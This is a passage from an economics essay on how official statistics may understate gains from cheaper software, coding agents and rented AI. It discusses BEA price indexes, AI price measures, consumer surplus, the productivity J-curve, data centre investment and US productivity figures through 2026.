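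BEA has tried to measure the price of custom and own-account software directly. It used data on over 8,000 software projects from 2006 to 2013, which recorded each project's size in "function points", a standard unit for how much a program does. Early results showed prices falling by 10 to 25 percent a year, while the official index was rising by about 1 percent. BEA tested dozens of versions of the estimate and then gave up because the results varied too much to trust.

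### The same program at half the cost

Suppose a bank's programmers take 10,000 hours to write a loan-approval program, at $100 an hour. BEA records an investment of $1 million. A year later a second bank uses coding agents to write an identical program in 5,000 hours, for $500,000. An hour of programming still costs $100, so the price index hardly moves, and real investment appears to fall by half. A correct index would have fallen by half, leaving real investment at $1 million.

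The same error would hide the whole gain in the economy of 1,000 workers. The next table shows the result if all of that economy's software is own-account and the price index does not change when the cost of a program halves.

| Case | True change in real output | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ten programmers move to other jobs | +1% | none |
| (b) All 20 keep writing software | +1% to +2% | none |
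| (c) Ten programmers stay idle | none | −1% |

In case (a), the ten programmers produce an extra 1,000 in their new jobs, but measured software investment falls by 1,000, which cancels out the gain. In case (b), firms spend the same amount on programmers as before, so the 20 extra programs don't appear in the accounts. If those programs help firms sell more in later years, GDP will include the additional sales.

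The problem is smaller in the real economy. US firms invested $97 billion in own-account software in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. Custom software, for which BEA uses the same kind of index, came to at least another $240 billion. Together they make up a little over 1 percent of GDP. If this software became 19 percent cheaper and the index missed the whole price drop, measured GDP would be about 0.2 percent too low. That is a third of the 0.6 percent direct gain from a 19 percent saving on all software.

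### How large the errors have been

In BEA-funded work, Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM, estimated the error in the official software index for 2015–21. He treated a company's technology department as a producer that buys programmers' time, cloud computing and licensed software, and also uses free open-source code. The department's output has no market price, so he calculated a "shadow price", which rises with the cost of these inputs and falls as the department becomes more productive. This price fell by 6.4 percent a year, while the official index fell by 2.0 percent. Correcting this 4.4-point difference would raise annual GDP growth by about 0.1 percentage points. That is roughly what one would expect if software is 3 percent of GDP, since 3 percent of 4.4 is 0.13.

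The shadow price covers everything the department does, and software makes up only about half of its resources. Some of the fall therefore comes from cheaper computing, so the 4.4 points are a doubtful estimate for software alone. But Fleming cites estimates by Byrne and Corrado that software prices also fell, by 3.5 to 5.5 percent a year in different periods between 1994 and 2014.

The official price index for consumer software fell by about 5 percent a year for 25 years. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, report that it then rose by about 20 percent between November 2025 and March 2026, an annual rate of 73 percent. BEA takes this index from the consumer price index, where the category also includes flash drives. Their prices had risen by around 70 percent because data centres were buying so many memory chips. Barbarino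 and colleagues estimate that flash drives and blank discs account for between a tenth and a quarter of the rise in the index.

Much of the rest may come from AI features. If a company raises a subscription from $20 to $25 because customers now use its AI assistant twice as much, BLS records a price rise of 25 percent, even though each use has become cheaper. The index has no explicit adjustment for quality. Barbarino and colleagues tried one based on how much leading AI models had improved on benchmark tests over those months. In one of their scenarios, this adjustment and a correction for the flash drives together removed well over half of the rise. Test scores are a poor guide to what an assistant in a spreadsheet is worth, so the result shows little more than how uncertain the index is.

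The price index for business software fell in early 2026 while the consumer index was rising sharply. According to FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment*, the business index rose at an annual rate of 7.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at a rate of 11.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The cost of making software surely did not change that much. Over the five quarters to March 2026, the index fell by about 6 percent, which is more believable but still weak evidence about the effect of coding agents.

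### Rented AI and its price

Firms rent most of their AI through the cloud, and the national accounts treat that rent as an intermediate input. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that this hides how much AI capital firms use. If an insurer bought its own servers and models to sort claims, the accounts would record the purchase as investment by the insurer. When it instead pays a cloud provider $1 million a year for the same service, the investment is recorded under the provider, and the insurer's fee counts only as a current expense. A researcher comparing industries would then conclude that insurers hardly use AI.

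This mostly moves capital and income between industries without changing total GDP. The accounts understate GDP only when a firm uses rented AI to build something that lasts, such as a model trained on its own claims records, and they fail to count the result as an investment. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and services at $72 billion in 2025. Even if American firms had spent all of that on lasting assets that the accounts missed, counting those assets would have raised US GDP by only about 0.2 percent.

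The price of AI is harder to measure because no official index covers it. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from 21 releases of leading models between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, and the price per token fell by 24.5 percent a year. Divided by each model's score on a combined scale of benchmark results, the price fell by 38.5 percent a year, with a confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and it affects the result. Adding 100 points to every score would make the estimated fall in price smaller, even though the models would be the same.

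*Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), estimates that the price of AI falls by 94 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance, and they adjust for the growing length of models' answers. Bontadini and colleagues follow the newest models, which tend to be expensive. By their method a dollar buys 1.6 times as much AI as it did the year before, compared with about 16 times as much by Korinek and McKelvey's.

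Korinek and McKelvey use their own price index to calculate that US output of AI services and new models, minus inputs such as electricity, grew by about 2,600 percent in 2024, while spending on it grew by only 145 percent. If all the improvement in quality passed directly into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound.

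The Fisher index that BEA uses for GDP roughly reproduces the figure for 2024, but there is good reason to distrust it. When a price falls this fast, the result depends almost entirely on which year's prices one uses. The growth in AI output was worth about $1.1 trillion, or 4 percent of GDP, at 2023 prices, but about $100 billion, or 0.3 percent, at 2024 prices. The index takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives about 2 percent.

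A more basic objection is that AI is mostly an intermediate input, and GDP already includes whatever firms produce with it. If a law firm's AI model becomes 16 times better value but the firm gives its clients the same advice as before, the improvement has not raised the firm's output. The accounts would miss a real gain only if the advice got better or cheaper and the price index for legal services did not reflect it. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that the error is large enough today to change headline growth materially. They are concerned about the future. Earlier digital technologies needed people to use them, which limited both the gains and the errors, and this limit would weaken if AI could replace those people.

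### Free chatbots and free code

GDP values goods at what buyers pay, so it leaves out consumer surplus. When someone stops buying a $20 road atlas every year and uses a free map on her phone, GDP can fall even though she is better off. Many people use chatbots without paying, and the national accounts record no consumer spending for that use.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave American consumers a surplus of $97 billion in 2024. In an online experiment, they offered people money to give up these tools for a month, and the average user wanted about $98. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million users gives the total, roughly 0.3 percent of GDP. The estimate is rough because people may find it hard to put a price on something they have never had to pay for. It also covers everything people do with chatbots, most of which has nothing to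 do with cheaper software.

The best-known estimate for open-source software is far larger. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024) used the length of the code and programmers' wages to estimate the cost of rewriting the open-source programs that firms and websites used. Rewriting each program once would cost $4.15 billion. If every firm that used a program had to write its own copy, the cost would be $8.8 trillion.

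The $8.8 trillion does not measure output missing from GDP. Without free software, firms would buy programs from a publisher or do without them rather than each write their own. GDP also already includes much of the benefit, because firms use open-source code to make things they sell. The method has the same flaw as the official treatment of own-account software. If coding agents halved the cost of rewriting the programs, the programs' estimated value would also halve.

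Free goods matter a great deal to whether people are better off, but less to the claim about total output, because GDP has never included consumer surplus, whether from chatbots or from bread. A reader who enjoys a wider choice of novels is better off, but that gain would not make the fifth premise true.

### The productivity J-curve

Even if software prices were measured perfectly, measured productivity could fall for a while after firms adopt a valuable technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. To use AI well, firms have to train their staff and redesign their work. This takes time and money and brings benefits for years, so it is an investment,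 but the national accounts mostly do not count it as one.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9.5 million, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. True output is still $10 million, because the redesign work is worth $500,000 a year. The five then go back to making goods, and the new organisation, which cost $1 million, adds $200,000 a year to sales. Measured productivity rises by 7.4 percent, although the true increase is 2 percent. Growth accounting also attributes that 2 percent to TFP, because it omits the $1 million asset that produced the gain.

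Syverson reports that he and his co-authors found that, for earlier technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade and the total error could exceed 10 percent. Slow growth in the first years of AI would therefore neither prove that AI is useless nor be a sign of hidden success.

### Why mismeasurement did not explain the last slowdown

Economists have argued before about whether the statistics miss digital output. US labour productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, then slowed to about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. Smartphones, search engines and social networks spread during the slowdown, so economists had reason to suspect that the national accounts were missing what these technologies produced.

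David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether measurement errors explained the productivity slowdown in 2016, as did Syverson in 2017. According to Korinek and McKelvey, both studies concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain it. If missing digital output were the cause, productivity should also have slowed most in the countries where digital technology was most important, but the size of the slowdown did not follow that pattern.

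This explanation also requires the measurement error to have grown after 2004. If the accounts understate growth by 0.1 points a year both before and after that date, the error cancels out when the two periods are compared. Fleming's correction of 0.1 points would explain only a fifteenth of the slowdown even if software prices had been perfectly accurate before 2004, and the estimates by Byrne and Corrado suggest that they were not.

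The same test applies to AI. Anyone who believes the accounts miss a large gain from coding agents has to show that the measurement errors have grown since the agents appeared. There is reason to think they have, because BEA's productivity allowance for programmers is low and does not directly account for agents. But the calculations above put the missing software at about 0.2 percent of GDP, spread over several years.

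### Building data centres and using software

Data centre construction is the part of the AI boom that is easiest to see in GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues report that a group of large technology companies spent more than $275 billion on buildings and equipment in the first three quarters of 2025, more than the $245 billion they spent in all of 2024. But much of the equipment is imported. If a company installs $100 million of servers and imports $70 million of them, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $30 million.

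| Contribution of technology investment to annualised US GDP growth, 2025 | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|
| First quarter | almost 0.3 points |
| Second quarter | 0.6 points |
| Third quarter | 0.2 points |

Before subtracting imports, the contribution in the first quarter was more than 1 percentage point. Some commentators used such figures to argue that AI was responsible for nearly all US growth. Demand for technology accounted for most of the increase in total demand in the first half of the year, but foreign factories met much of it.

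Once a data centre is running, its owner sells computing. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a fully used data centre can earn back its cost in about a year. Sales to households, governments and foreign customers add directly to GDP. But these sales are the AI industry's own output, and they would count towards GDP even if no customer used the service to produce more.

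These sales can also raise measured labour productivity, because data centres employ few people. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the staff of US AI data centres cost about $0.4 billion in 2025, while the computing was worth $219 billion. If a foreign company rents that computing, American output rises and American working hours barely change. Measuring the effect of cheaper software on the rest of the economy requires looking at the output of the firms that use it.

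### US productivity up to late 2026

Syverson's essay puts US productivity growth at about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. If the faster rate continued for ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than at the old rate. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But single quarters are erratic. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the whole year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), so the other three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6 percent.

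The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of the initial improvement. Growth picked up in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT and well before coding agents. Syverson points out that Americans had begun to change jobs and start businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. He thinks AI may be contributing by now. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. In their analysis, most of which they completed in June 2026, they find that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, and the pickup probably reflects causes that came before generative AI spread. They expect large and lasting effects eventually.

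The latest figures do not show a second acceleration either. Firms adopted coding agents quickly in 2025 and 2026, yet growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was almost the same as the average since mid-2022. One year is too short to tell whether the agents raised productivity, because other influences on it may have weakened at the same time.

Comparing industries could in principle separate AI's effect from those other influences. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of the sector's firms using AI in 2025. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, such as information and finance, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with low AI use and a large improvement. The relationship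 was more than twice as strong without retail, though Syverson warns against dropping a case because it does not fit. Most of 2019–25 also came before firms used generative AI much, so a sector's success in those years may have had other causes, and successful firms may have been more ready to try AI.

The national figures are too imprecise to reveal a gain of the expected size. Coding tools might directly add 0.2 to 0.6 percent to GDP. Spread over three years, that is 0.07 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. That revision was as large as the biggest annual effect expected from coding tools.
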